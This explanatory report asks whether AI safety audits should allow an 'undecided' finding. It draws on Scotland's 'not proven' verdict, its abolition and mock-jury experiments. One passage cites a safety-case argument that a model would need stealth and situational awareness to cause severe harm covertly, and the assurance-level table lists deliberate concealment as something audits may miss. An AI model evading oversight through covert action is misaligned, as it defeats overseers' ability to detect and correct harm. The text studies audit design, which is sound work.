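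Case proves that a record system passes only if every part the auditor examines passes, and that one failing part fails the whole system. So if one part is indeterminate and the rest pass, the auditor can report neither a pass nor a failure. Case also shows that two pieces of software can each pass alone and still cause a fault together, so the auditor must examine them in combination. This is a formal version of the abstraction error of assuming that safe components make a safe system.

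The strict rule is less practical for large audits. If an audit covers 20 independent claims and each has a 95 percent chance of a clear answer, the chance that all 20 get one is only about 36 percent. Most such audits would contain at least one undecided claim, so a single overall label would usually be "undecided" or "shown unsafe".

R-BED has no overall score. The decision to deploy depends on which claims are unresolved and how serious they are, so 19 supported claims cannot make up for an unresolved one about an irreversible harm.

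The Discovery Certification Protocol reports two decisions separately. "Core" covers whether the agent's result was useful and whether similar agents could reach it without new measurements. "Evidence" covers whether the measurements helped. The yacht and radar audits both passed Core because none of 96 agents without measurements reached the target in either case, which put the upper bound on their success rate at 4.7 percent, under the 5 percent limit. The Core result stood even though the Evidence result was inconclusive.

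AgentS4D's headline figure is the share of all runs that were unsafe, 68.0 percent, which counts inconclusive runs the same way as safe ones. The effect is small overall but larger for some agents, and agents with the same score can have different amounts of missing evidence. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the Claude Code and OpenClaw software were each unsafe in 152 of 328 runs, or 46.3 percent, but Claude Code had 22 inconclusive runs and OpenClaw had 9. If all of those had been unsafe, Claude Code's rate would have been 53.0 percent and OpenClaw's 49.1 percent.

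Kim and colleagues give the whole system one of four grades, and a middle grade as well as the lowest has an undecided element. A system gets the third grade if it meets basic expectations but there is a "lack of evidence" that it follows best practice. Its developer may be ignoring best practice, or following it but keeping poor records.

### Grading the auditor's confidence

Brundage and colleagues instead use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how confident auditors can be in a conclusion. The levels depend mainly on how long the audit lasts, how much the auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company.

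| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to models' internals, safety documents and staff | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
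| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that are new to the experts |

Only level 1 had been tried when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 during 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the highest levels cost several million dollars a year, but they consider these figures very uncertain.

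An assurance level is separate from a verdict. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Auditors with complete access could also remain undecided. For example, if a model does harm in 3 of 300 trials, those trials can't establish whether its true rate of harm is above or below 1 percent, even if the auditors have inspected every document in the company.

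In the sample conclusion for level 1, imaginary auditors write that after a three-week evaluation through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model), "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is better than many real conclusions because it gives the length of the evaluation, the type of access and the risk. But neither the conclusion nor its level gives the number of attempts, the success rate that would count as "reliably", or the chance that the tests would have caught a model with the ability.

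A level 1 audit can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, so a clean result will often leave safety against the most capable attackers undecided. A working attack would settle the question even in a short audit. Giving the whole report one level would hide the fact that finding an ability is more conclusive than failing to find it.

A more useful conclusion might be that the model completed no novel attacks in 300 independent attempts, which puts its success rate below 1 percent for attackers with similar tools but leaves the rate with better tools undecided. This is hardly longer than the original, and it shows readers which further test would help.

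The sample conclusions for the higher levels sound firmer, partly because none of them is a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. At level 2 the auditors confirm that they reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure. At level 3 they confirm that the company did no large undisclosed training runs, and at level 4 that it obeyed agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks. All of this would be valuable to know, but a company could follow its release procedure perfectly while relying on a test that was too weak.

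### Would a level, a number or a written argument work better?

An assurance level is most useful alongside a verdict, since a regulator can't act on the level alone. If a three-week audit ends undecided, a longer one might find the answer, so the regulator might order more testing. If an audit is still undecided after several years with full access, that suggests present methods can't answer the question, and the regulator might rely on outside safeguards instead.

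A published confidence bound is more informative than any of the three labels because readers can compare it with their own thresholds. The 6.0 percent bound in Srivastava's example is good enough for a small pilot with a 10 percent limit, but Srivastava notes that a general release would need a far lower limit. Someone who saw only the label "supported" could rely on the result for a purpose it doesn't fit.

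Bounds can sometimes cover missing records too. If all 128 inconclusive runs in AgentS4D had been unsafe, the overall rate would have been 70.0 percent instead of 68.0, so the researchers could have published that range. But auditors can't calculate a meaningful bound for a system they never saw, or for a test that may not detect the danger, and a third outcome is most useful in such cases. R-BED allows for them by requiring either an upper bound on the remaining risk or an explicit statement that the evidence is insufficient to give one. The organisation may never leave the risk blank or enter zero.

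Unlike a label or a number, a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, can explain which dangers the developer considered, which safeguards matter and why the tests represent real use. But it takes longer to read and is harder to compare across companies, and the developer who writes it wants to persuade the reader. Someone independent still has to judge each step. Under the assurance levels, auditors would begin checking most or all of a safety case at level 2. They would need a way to record that a step is neither established nor refuted, so a third outcome would be useful inside a safety case as well as in place of one.

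The structure of the argument also determines how much an undecided step matters. In its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model would need both stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm covertly. If auditors agreed with that premise and found that the model lacked stealth, they could conclude that it was unable to cause such harm, even if the tests of awareness were undecided. Under a rule that every part must pass, the same evidence would leave the whole case undecided.

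## Why did Scotland have a "not proven" verdict, and why did it abolish it?

Scotland's "not proven" verdict arose by accident and lasted almost 300 years. Courts used it alongside "not guilty", with the same legal effect and no agreed difference in meaning. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it in 2025. Several of the complaints that led to abolition concerned features specific to Scottish trials, but others would also apply to an undecided audit.

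### From single facts to a whole case

In the early 17th century, Scottish juries declared the accused either "culpable and convict" or "innocent and acquit". By the end of the century, the indictment listed the facts that mattered to the charge, the jury found each one "proven" or "not proven", and the judge decided whether the proven facts made the accused guilty.

Phalen (2018), in *Overcoming the Opposition to a Third Verdict*, attributes the change to juries' refusal to convict people under unpopular laws. Whiteley adds the more technical explanation that judges asked juries about the facts alone because new facts could come out during a trial and lawyers kept disputing whether the alleged facts amounted to a crime.

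In 1728 a jury rebelled against this arrangement. Carnegie of Finhaven had clearly killed the Earl of Strathmore without meaning to. If the jurors found the killing proven, the judge would in effect have to convict Carnegie of murder and sentence him to hang. The defence lawyer, Robert Dundas, persuaded them to reclaim an older right to judge the whole case, and they returned a verdict of "not guilty".

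Juries kept using "not proven", but now as a verdict on the whole charge. According to Chalmers and colleagues, it accounted for as many as three-quarters of acquittals in the late 19th century and about 30 percent of jury acquittals in recent years. Sheriffs and justices of the peace, who try less serious cases without a jury, could use it too.

The older form was more informative. A jury that found nine facts proven and one not proven showed the judge which fact the prosecution had failed to prove. After 1728, "not proven" could mean that the evidence was insufficient on one point, several or all of them.

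Some judges tried to explain the not proven verdict to juries. According to the Scottish Government's consultation paper *The not proven verdict and related reforms*, these explanations led to appeals claiming that the judges had misdirected the jury, so the appeal court discouraged judges from giving them.

### How often did courts use it?

The share of "not proven" verdicts depends heavily on which cases are counted. The Scottish Government's *Criminal proceedings statistics* (2026) reports that 872 of the 73,224 people prosecuted in 2023–24 received the verdict. That is 1.2 percent of everyone prosecuted but 22 percent of those acquitted. In the courts that use juries for trials, 36 percent of those acquitted received it.

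The overall share of acquittals had changed little in decades. It was 17 percent in 1986, according to figures in Hansard (1998), the record of the UK Parliament.

Rape cases attracted the most attention. The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill* (2023), a research briefing, gives government figures for rape and attempted rape over five years, from which the percentages below follow:

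| Year | People prosecuted | Not guilty | Not proven | Not proven, share of prosecutions | Not proven, share of acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 251 | 106 | 42 | 17% | 28% |
| 2017–18 | 246 | 87 | 48 | 20% | 36% |
| 2018–19 | 313 | 97 | 70 | 22% | 42% |
| 2019–20 | 299 | 94 | 74 | 25% | 44% |
| 2020–21 | 152 | 31 | 42 | 28% | 58% |

The percentages for the last of these years are based on fewer cases because the pandemic disrupted the courts. Even so, the number of not proven verdicts for rape had already risen far above the 10 recorded in 2010–11, according to the Scottish Government's *Not proven verdict of homicide and rape/attempted rape* (2022).

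In 2019–20, people prosecuted for rape were about five times as likely to receive a not proven verdict as people prosecuted in the jury courts generally. Most of that gap came from the higher acquittal rate in rape cases, which was 56 percent, compared with roughly one in six across the jury courts. The rest came from juries' preference for "not proven" over "not guilty" in rape cases.

Juries also often chose "not proven" when acquitting in homicide cases. The Scottish Government's *Criminal proceedings in Scotland* for 2018–19 shows that the verdict made up 39 percent of acquittals for homicide, 40 percent for rape and 10 percent for motor vehicle offences. The rape figure is slightly lower than the later count in the table. Scottish Legal News' *Not proven* used these official figures to correct a commentator's claim about how often courts used the verdict.

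Ross, a senior criminal lawyer quoted in Scottish Legal News' *FOI reveals ‘not proven’ least used verdict in sexual offence trials*, denied that juries used the verdict disproportionately in rape cases. He pointed out that conviction rates are also lower in England and Wales, where juries have no such option. That is a fair reply to the claim that the verdict caused the acquittals, because many of the same juries might have chosen "not guilty" without it. But it doesn't explain why juries that acquitted people of rape chose "not proven" so often.

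### The case against the verdict

Lord Cockburn, a Scottish judge, published an influential attack on the verdict in 1846. Under the presumption of innocence, a person is innocent in law unless the prosecution proves them guilty. Cockburn objected that a second kind of acquittal cast suspicion on some acquitted people without proving anything against them.

At meetings the Scottish Government held between 2019 and 2020, participants described people who had trouble with background checks and licence applications after a not proven verdict. Some thought lawyers underestimated the verdict's stigma because it might appear only years after the trial.

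Survivors of sexual offences told the government that nobody had prepared them for the verdict and that officials could not explain it satisfactorily afterwards. Some called it a "cop out". Supporters had argued that the verdict let jurors show that they believed the alleged victim even though they could not convict. Survivors replied that it felt no better than "not guilty" and left them with more uncertainty.

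The survivors' reply shows a weakness in the argument about signals. A signal works only if the sender and the receiver agree on what it means, but jurors in mock trials gave different reasons for choosing "not proven". A complainer could not tell whether her jury had believed her, found her account and the accused's equally plausible, or chosen the verdict as a compromise between jurors who disagreed.

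Critics also thought "not proven" let juries avoid a hard decision. Scottish juries did not need to compromise to avoid deadlock, because a guilty verdict required eight votes out of 15 and anything less meant acquittal. But jurors who wanted to convict might accept "not proven" more readily than "not guilty". Chalmers and colleagues argue that the verdict risked damaging public confidence whether juries used it this way or only seemed to.

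### The case for keeping it

Defenders valued the verdict mainly as a protection against wrongful conviction. The law requires a juror to acquit if they think the accused probably committed the crime but the evidence falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the only acquittal is "not guilty", which sounds like a declaration of innocence, the juror may be tempted to convict instead.

The danger was greater in Scotland because eight of 15 jurors were enough to convict. Most of the defence lawyers and judges at the government's meetings wanted to keep three verdicts, and some warned against changing one part of the system without the rest. Scotland requires corroboration, meaning at least two sources of evidence for the essential facts, and defenders of the three-verdict system saw these rules as balancing one another.

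The mock-jury research did suggest that removing "not proven" might lead to more guilty verdicts in close cases. This would support the case for keeping the verdict only if the extra convictions were wrongful, and we cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether they were. Chalmers and colleagues doubted that "not proven" prevented wrongful convictions and thought other measures would do so more effectively.

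The verdict's other attraction was accuracy. Whiteley and Dicey both read "not proven" as meaning that the jury believed in neither guilt nor innocence. If judges had told juries this, each verdict would have had a clear meaning. Whiteley concedes that, without such an instruction, juries may have misapplied the verdict for centuries.

Daughety and Reinganum (2015) report that, in their earlier economic model, a Scottish-style verdict gave the public more information about guilt than a two-way verdict did, so people outside the court made fewer mistakes about which defendants to shun. In a real court, that benefit would depend on juries using "not guilty" and "not proven" consistently.

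Some lawyers preferred to drop "not guilty" instead and keep "not proven". A jury choosing between "proven" and "not proven" would rule only on whether the prosecution had made its case. In the government's consultation, 41 percent of respondents favoured those two verdicts if Scotland had to reduce the number, while 50 percent favoured "guilty" and "not guilty". Opponents thought the language was too lawyerly for the public and could prolong the stigma.

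### Bray's proposal for the United States

American criminal courts have only two verdicts, although people have occasionally tried to give a third. Phalen recounts that the jury at former Vice President Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial declared him "not proved to be guilty". Chief Justice John Marshall recorded the verdict as "not guilty". In 1999, Senator Arlen Specter cited Scots law and tried to vote "not proven" at President Clinton's impeachment trial, but the Senate also recorded his votes as "not guilty".

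Samuel Bray proposed adopting the third verdict in a 2005 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, arguing in part that it would help innocent defendants. Bray reasons that the public knows a high standard of proof lets some guilty people go free, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Laudan in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?* (2010). People therefore view any acquittal in a two-verdict system with suspicion, and no official statement can change that. If juries could return "not proven" in doubtful cases, "not guilty" would do more to clear a person's name.

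The main reply is that the suspicion does not disappear but falls more heavily on other people, some of whom are also innocent. Suppose juries acquit 100 people, of whom 40 are innocent. An observer who knows only this should put the chance that any one of them is guilty at 60 percent. Now suppose the juries divide them imperfectly:

- They find 30 people not guilty, of whom 25 are innocent. The chance of guilt in this group falls to 17 percent.
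- They return "not proven" for the other 70, of whom 15 are innocent. The chance of guilt in this group rises to 79 percent.

Compared with two verdicts, three give observers more information and leave 25 innocent people better off. The other 15 look guiltier, and they have no further trial in which to clear their names. Whether the third verdict is worthwhile depends on how well juries can tell innocent defendants from guilty ones and how much harm the added suspicion does.

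Chalmers and colleagues note that innocent people found not guilty in California can also clear their names by applying for a declaration of "factual innocence", which brings a right to compensation. People who don't apply are still fully acquitted, though some observers might wonder why they didn't.

How much a declaration of innocence reassures people depends on the standard of proof behind it. Laudan discusses a proposal by another scholar, Leipold, to expunge the record of anyone a court or jury finds innocent, but considers Leipold's standard too weak to exonerate people convincingly.

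### Picinali's intermediate verdicts

Scotland's third verdict changed only the label on an acquittal. Picinali (2022), in *Justice in-between*, studies verdicts between acquittal and conviction. In an article with the same main title, Picinali uses decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to argue that a system with at least one intermediate verdict is better than a two-verdict system. Each verdict would have its own standard of proof, and any sanction would be more severe the higher the probability of guilt.

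One of Picinali's options is a "conditional acquittal", after which the accused could face a second trial, unlike after a full acquittal (Duff 2024, reviewing the book). English law allows a retrial after an ordinary acquittal in serious cases if new and compelling evidence emerges, so Picinali's scheme would give fully acquitted people more certainty that their case was over.

A simplified example shows why the consequence matters. Suppose society assigns these costs to each verdict, with the cost of acquitting a guilty person set at 1:

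| Verdict | Cost if the accused is innocent | Cost if the accused is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional acquittal | 2 | 0.4 |
| Full acquittal | 0 | 1 |

A court that can only convict or fully acquit minimizes expected loss by convicting when the probability of guilt exceeds about 91 percent. If it can also acquit conditionally, it should do so between 77 and 95 percent, convict above that range, and acquit fully below it. Conditional acquittal therefore replaces some convictions as well as some full acquittals.

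If prosecutors rarely found new evidence, the loss from conditionally acquitting a guilty person might be 0.9 instead of 0.4, and a conditional acquittal would not be the best choice at any probability of guilt. Scotland's "not proven" had the same legal consequences as "not guilty" for both guilty and innocent defendants, so in this calculation it could never be the better choice. It was worse for innocent people once stigma counted as a loss.

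The calculation leaves out the moral objection that a conditional acquittal imposes the threat of a second trial, itself a burden, on people whom no court has found guilty.

### How Parliament abolished the verdict

Bills and amendments to abolish the "not proven" verdict failed at Westminster in 1969, 1993 and 1995, and in 1975 the Thomson Committee on criminal procedure recommended keeping all three verdicts. The 1993 attempt followed the trial of Francis Auld, whom the Crown later tried and failed to prosecute again.

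In 2013 Michael McMahon, a member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP), introduced a bill that would have abolished "not proven" and required two-thirds of jurors to agree on a conviction. The parliament's Justice Committee supported the first change but not the second. The government wanted research on juries before it changed anything, and in February 2016 MSPs rejected the bill by 80 votes to 28.

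The government then commissioned that research, published it in 2019, and opened a public consultation in December 2021. Sixty-two percent of respondents favoured two verdicts, but seven of the eight legal organisations wanted to keep three.

The government's bill, introduced in April 2023, originally provided for juries of 12, with eight votes needed to convict. *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill* (2025), a Scottish Parliament briefing written before the final vote, reports that the Criminal Justice Committee decided that "not proven" had "had its day", but saw no compelling evidence for the changes to juries. The government agreed to keep 15 jurors and asked for ten votes to convict, up from eight.

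It raised the majority because it expected abolition to produce more convictions in finely balanced trials. Several MSPs were uneasy about combining two changes that could have opposite effects on convictions. Under the new rule, a jury that votes nine to six for guilty must acquit, but the old rule required a conviction. Nobody knew how often juries split that way, and one committee member warned that the changes might reduce convictions for rape and other sexual offences.

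According to the Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill* page, MSPs passed the final version on 17 September 2025 by 71 votes to 46, with one abstention. It became law on 30 October. The two-thirds majority rule and the abolition of "not proven" both took effect on 1 January 2026. The Justice Secretary, Angela Constance, defended the two changes together as a "proportionate and balanced reform".

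Some trials already under way could still end in "not proven". The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the new rules applied to a jury trial only if the court had not read the indictment to the jury by 1 January, and to a case without a jury if the first witness had not taken the oath by then.

The Law Society, the professional body for Scottish solicitors, still thinks Scotland should have kept "not proven" as a safeguard. It welcomes the larger majority as a response to its concerns, but notes that ten votes out of 15 is well short of the unanimous or nearly unanimous verdicts required in England and Wales. It plans to monitor the results.

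The public seems more comfortable with the change. In a 2026 YouGov poll, *Most Scots prefer the more standard two-verdict system*, 54 percent of Scots preferred two verdicts and 33 percent preferred three. People over 50 were more likely than younger adults to prefer two.

No official figures on verdicts under the new rules appear to have come out yet, as the statistics the Scottish Government released in March 2026 cover 2023–24. Newer figures will not easily separate the effect of abolition from that of the larger majority, because both changes began on the same day. The Act also relaxed restrictions on jury research, so researchers may be able to study how real jurors vote, which would help more than conviction rates alone.

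### Which objections would apply to an audit?

Much of the trouble in Scotland arose because "not guilty" and "not proven" were both acquittals with the same consequence. No court had a reason to correct a jury that chose oddly between them. An audit scheme could give "undecided" and "shown safe" different consequences, so a company that disagreed with the auditor would have something definite to challenge.

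If audit outcomes had different consequences, auditors would also face a pressure that jurors did not. A developer that stands to lose months of sales from an undecided result will push hard for "shown safe", and an auditor who depends on that developer for future work may give in.

The lack of a definition is easier to fix, because auditors can define "undecided" before they begin and give their reasons afterwards. Scottish jurors deliberated in private and gave no reasons, so even a jury that understood the "not proven" verdict could not show why it had chosen that verdict.

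The complaint about compromise applies to audits almost unchanged. An audit team whose members disagree, or who would rather not call a client's model unsafe, could settle on "undecided". A numerical rule fixed in advance prevents this when the verdict depends on a count of failures. It helps less when the team has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. In that case, a second auditor working from the same records might be a better check.

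A "not proven" outcome would still carry some stigma for AI models, though less than it did for people. A company cannot invoke the presumption of innocence as Cockburn did for the accused, but the arithmetic in the reply to Bray applies to models as well as people. Once auditors classify the models with the best evidence as "shown safe", the remaining ones look more dangerous on average, including any that are harmless but hard to test. Their developers can pay for another test, whereas a person acquitted as "not proven" could not ask for another verdict.

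People who believe that an AI system has harmed them may find an undecided audit as unsatisfying as complainers found "not proven". Auditors could reduce that frustration by stating which test would settle the question, who should run it and when the result is due.

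## How does a third verdict change what jurors decide?

In simulated trials, people who could choose "not proven" chose "guilty" less often, and "not guilty" far less often, than people who had only those two verdicts. The effect of a third option depends on which verdict it replaces, because the defendant loses an exoneration if it replaces "not guilty" and avoids a conviction if it replaces "guilty".

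In theory, a second kind of acquittal should not affect convictions. The University of Glasgow School of Law's *Abolishing the "not proven" verdict* (2015) explains that jurors should first decide whether the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and only then consider which acquittal to use.

### The Scottish Government's experiment

The largest test is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019), by Ormston and colleagues. They recruited 969 people in Glasgow and Edinburgh, of whom 863 deliberated in 64 mock juries. Each jury watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial and then had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. Half the juries had two verdicts available and half had three. The researchers also varied jury size and the majority required, and they made the evidence in both trials finely balanced.

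| Juries | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with two verdicts | 3 | 24 | not available | 5 |
| 32 with three verdicts | 4 | 2 | 24 | 2 |

By these totals, "not proven" replaced "not guilty" almost completely and prevented no convictions. But both groups had so few convictions that the experiment could have detected only a large difference between them.

In questionnaires, individual jurors favoured "guilty" less often when they had three verdicts to choose from. Before deliberating, 38 percent of jurors with two verdicts favoured "guilty", compared with 28 percent of those with three. Afterwards, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. Group discussion can't have caused the gap, since it existed before deliberation. The gap made little difference to the juries' verdicts because 51 of the 64 juries began with a majority for acquittal, so a few more votes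 for acquittal would not have changed their result.

The experiment gives little support to the complaint that "not proven" let juries cut their discussions short. Deliberations averaged 45 minutes with three verdicts and 46 with two, and the Scottish Government found no difference in how many points of evidence jurors raised.

### What did jurors think "not proven" meant?

Ormston and colleagues asked participants what a jury should do if it thinks the accused is guilty but the evidence falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Seventy percent chose "not proven", 12 percent chose "not guilty", and 7 percent said either would do, which is the legally correct answer. The Scottish Government's full results show that another 5 percent would have convicted.

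Most participants therefore shared Forsyth's view that the verdict was for people the jury strongly suspected. But jurors' reasons for their own votes were more varied. In the rape trial, 28 percent of those who initially favoured "not proven" said it was hard to choose between the two accounts, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured "not guilty". This reason is closer to Dicey's view that the verdict was for juries convinced of neither guilt nor innocence. Jurors who favoured "not guilty" were more likely to mention the complainer's credibility.

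Earlier studies disagree about whether people who vote "not proven" are more suspicious of the accused than those who vote "not guilty". According to the Scottish Government's summary, Curley and colleagues found that people who chose "not proven" rated the likelihood of guilt at 58.0 on average, compared with 39.2 for those who chose "not guilty". Hope and colleagues found no significant difference.

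The mock juries rarely resolved these differences by discussing them. Of the 32 juries that could return "not proven", five never discussed what it meant and 16 mentioned it only briefly. The verdict was familiar enough that half of the juries that could not return it still brought it up.

Some jurors also believed that the accused could be tried again after "not proven" but not after "not guilty", although the law on retrials was the same for both. About a third of the participants in Hope, Greene and colleagues' *A third verdict option* (2008) thought a retrial was possible after "not proven", even though they had been told it was not. In a 1993 poll for the BBC, 48 percent of the Scottish public thought new evidence could lead to a retrial after the verdict, which was untrue at the time. These findings don't show that the belief changed anyone's vote, but a juror who held it could have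 seen "not proven" as a way to postpone the decision, when the verdict was almost always final.

### Which verdict did "not proven" replace?

The votes in a later experiment can support both readings. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2022), in *Proven and not proven*, showed 227 people with ties to Scotland a 53-minute film of a staged murder trial. Each person watched it online and gave a verdict without deliberating. Of the 78 people who could choose only "guilty" or "not guilty", 46 chose "guilty" and 32 "not guilty". Of the 79 who could also choose "not proven", 28 chose "guilty", 4 "not guilty" and 47 "not proven".

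If the 79 had voted in the same proportions as the 78, about 47 would have chosen "guilty" and 32 "not guilty". The difference shows where the "not proven" votes came from, assuming that nobody moved directly between the other two verdicts:

- About 28 replaced "not guilty". Nearly nine in ten of the people who would have cleared the accused withheld that exoneration when they had an alternative.
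- About 19 replaced "guilty". Four in ten of the people who would have convicted avoided doing so.

Most of the "not proven" votes therefore came from people who would have acquitted anyway. Those votes affected only the accused's reputation, while the other 19 could have changed the outcome of the trial.

In a close case, a shift of that size could change a jury's verdict. Under Scotland's old rule, eight votes out of 15 were enough to convict. If 15 jurors were drawn at random from people like those in the experiment and voted without discussion, the chance of conviction would be about 76 percent with two verdicts and 12 percent with three. Real juries deliberate, but discussion may not change the result much. In the Scottish Government's experiment, 30 of the 32 juries that needed only a simple majority returned the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start.

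In an earlier experiment, Curley and other colleagues played short recordings of two homicide cases to 128 people, mostly students, who chose from two verdicts in one case and three in the other. By the same calculation, the third verdict reduced "guilty" votes by 38.1 percent and "not guilty" votes by 74.4 percent.

| Experiment | Guilty, two → three verdicts | Not guilty, two → three verdicts | Not proven | Share of "not proven" votes that replaced "guilty" |
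|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curley, homicide recordings | 33% → 20% | 67% → 17% | 63% | 20% |
| Scottish Government, before deliberation | 38% → 28% | 62% → 23% | 50% | about 20% |
| Scottish Government, after deliberation | 31% → 22% | 69% → 14% | 65% | about 14% |
| Curley, murder film | 59% → 35% | 41% → 5% | 59% | 40% |

Across these results, "not proven" replaced between a quarter and two-fifths of the "guilty" votes, and between three-fifths and nine-tenths of the "not guilty" votes. Nearly all the "not proven" votes must therefore come from "not guilty" when the evidence persuades few people to convict, but many will come from "guilty" when it persuades most of them.

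This helps explain why earlier researchers thought the verdict had little effect on convictions. Smithson and colleagues (2007) had 104 people read about a murder trial and a civil case. They concluded that "not proven" drew people away from acquittal more than from conviction. But in the murder case, only 9 of the 52 people who could choose between two verdicts convicted, so the third verdict had few convictions to replace. With three verdicts, 5 of 52 convicted.

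Hope and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 104 people read a summary of a sexual assault trial. When they could choose from two verdicts, 61 percent convicted, compared with 52 percent when they had three, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, 142 people in small juries read about a physical assault, in versions with weak, moderate or strong evidence. Overall, 35 percent favoured conviction with two verdicts and 22 percent with three. According to the Scottish Government's review, the number of verdicts made a difference only when the evidence was moderate.

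Several of these studies were too small to detect an effect on convictions. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,778 individual verdicts from ten mock trials. For the Scottish Government's trials, it used the jurors' views before deliberation. Only three of the ten trials showed a significant fall in convictions when analysed alone, but across all ten the conviction rate fell from 39 percent to 29 percent. After allowing for differences between the trials, Jackson and colleagues estimated that a third verdict cut the odds of a conviction by about 41 percent, with a plausible range of 24 to 54 percent. It cut the odds of a "not guilty" vote by 88 percent.

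The only trial with the opposite result was the civil case from Smithson and colleagues, in which a city council was sued over a death. With two verdicts available, 26 of 52 people found against the council, and with three, 33 of 52 did. A difference of seven votes could easily be chance, so the result should be applied to AI companies with caution, even though this was the only trial with an organisation as the defendant.

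### Is it the number of verdicts or the wording?

Curley and colleagues also gave a third group of 70 people a choice between "proven" and "not proven". Twenty (29 percent) chose "proven", compared with 59 percent who chose "guilty" in the group with the usual two verdicts. The conviction rate was lower even without a third option, which suggests that the wording was at least partly responsible.

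The researchers suggest that the word "proven" makes jurors concentrate on weaknesses in the evidence. But the median certainty their participants said they would need was 95 percent to return "proven" and 99 percent to return "guilty". This complicates the explanation, because a lower threshold should have produced more convictions.

The available verdicts may change how people act on their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. Curley reports in *Lee Curley writes for The Conversation* that when researchers asked jurors to estimate guilt before the vote, the estimates were the same under both verdict systems.

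Regulators should therefore test the wording of an audit form as well as the number of verdicts it offers. Even with identical evidence, an auditor may answer differently when asked whether a system is "shown safe" than when asked whether it is "safe".

### How far can we trust mock juries?

All the participants in these experiments knew that their verdicts would not affect a real defendant. Many read a summary or listened to a recording, and in most of the experiments participants gave verdicts without discussing the case. Even the Scottish Government's mock juries, which came closer to a real trial, saw about an hour of evidence and had at most 90 minutes to deliberate.

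Mock juries that had the option of "not proven" chose it in 24 of their 26 acquittals, compared with about 30 percent of acquittals by real juries. The finely balanced evidence in the mock trials probably made the verdict look more popular than it was.

Some critics think such differences rule out using the research to set policy. JUSTICE Scotland, a law reform group, found the Scottish Government's experiment interesting but did not think it should be the basis for changing the verdicts, according to Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* reports that research at University College London also casts doubt on mock juries as a guide to real jurors' attitudes.

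Chalmers and colleagues, who also worked on the Scottish experiment, reply that only a simulation can show the same trial to many juries while changing only the verdicts available. That is a good defence of the comparison between two and three verdicts, but a weaker defence of the exact percentages, which depend on the trials the researchers chose.

Nobody can say which verdicts were correct, because the trials were fictional or left guilt in dispute. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the same uncertainty applies to any change in real conviction rates.

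### What would carry over to auditors?

Auditors would probably also tend to choose a middle option when the evidence is mixed. If they behaved like the mock jurors, a third outcome would reduce both "shown safe" and "shown unsafe" findings, but it would reduce "shown safe", the counterpart of "not guilty", more.

The two kinds of replacement would have different merits in an audit. If the threshold for harm is 1 percent and a model does no harm in 100 trials, an auditor who changes "shown safe" to "undecided" has corrected a mistake. But if the model does harm in 10 of 300 trials, the evidence supports "shown unsafe", and an auditor who writes "undecided" is avoiding that finding.

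Written criteria let a reader tell these cases apart. They should also reduce the wording's influence on the verdict, at least when the verdict depends on a count. When it depends on judgement, auditors could use the order that jurors were supposed to follow. They would record whether the evidence establishes that the risk is above the threshold, then whether it establishes that the risk is below it, and write "undecided" only after answering no to both.

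Training and experience might also make people less likely to choose the middle option. Chalmers and colleagues report that "not proven" made up 14.7 percent of acquittals in Scottish cases tried without a jury, about half the rate among juries. But those cases were less serious, and lay justices decided some of them, so the difference may have little to do with expertise. Forensic examiners, who can report "inconclusive", are a closer comparison.

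Mock jurors also had nothing to gain or lose from their choice, whereas auditors may have a commercial interest in theirs. The belief that "not proven" kept a case open was mistaken in Scotland, but it would be true of an undecided audit. That gives auditors a better reason to choose "not proven", and perhaps makes it easier to choose too often.

The ten trials that Jackson and colleagues combined involved only mock jurors, so they can't show how large any of these effects would be among auditors. A regulator could measure this by giving assessors the test records of models whose abilities are already known, and randomly assigning the assessors to a form with two outcomes or three. The regulator would need about 320 independent verdicts for each form to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift as large as the fall in convictions from 39 to 29 percent. Unlike the jury researchers, it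 would know the right answers, so it could count how many "undecided" verdicts had replaced correct findings and how many had replaced wrong ones.

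## How have readers understood undecided findings in other fields?

Most mock jurors reserved "not proven" for people they thought guilty, although the law gave the verdict no such meaning. Accountants, cancer researchers, doctors and forensic scientists also report undecided findings, and specialists in these fields have warned that some readers mistake "we don't know" for reassurance and others mistake it for a warning. Researchers have tested only a few of these misreadings on actual readers. The evidence for the rest is complaints and corrections from people who write or use the findings.

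### Financial auditors and the disclaimer of opinion

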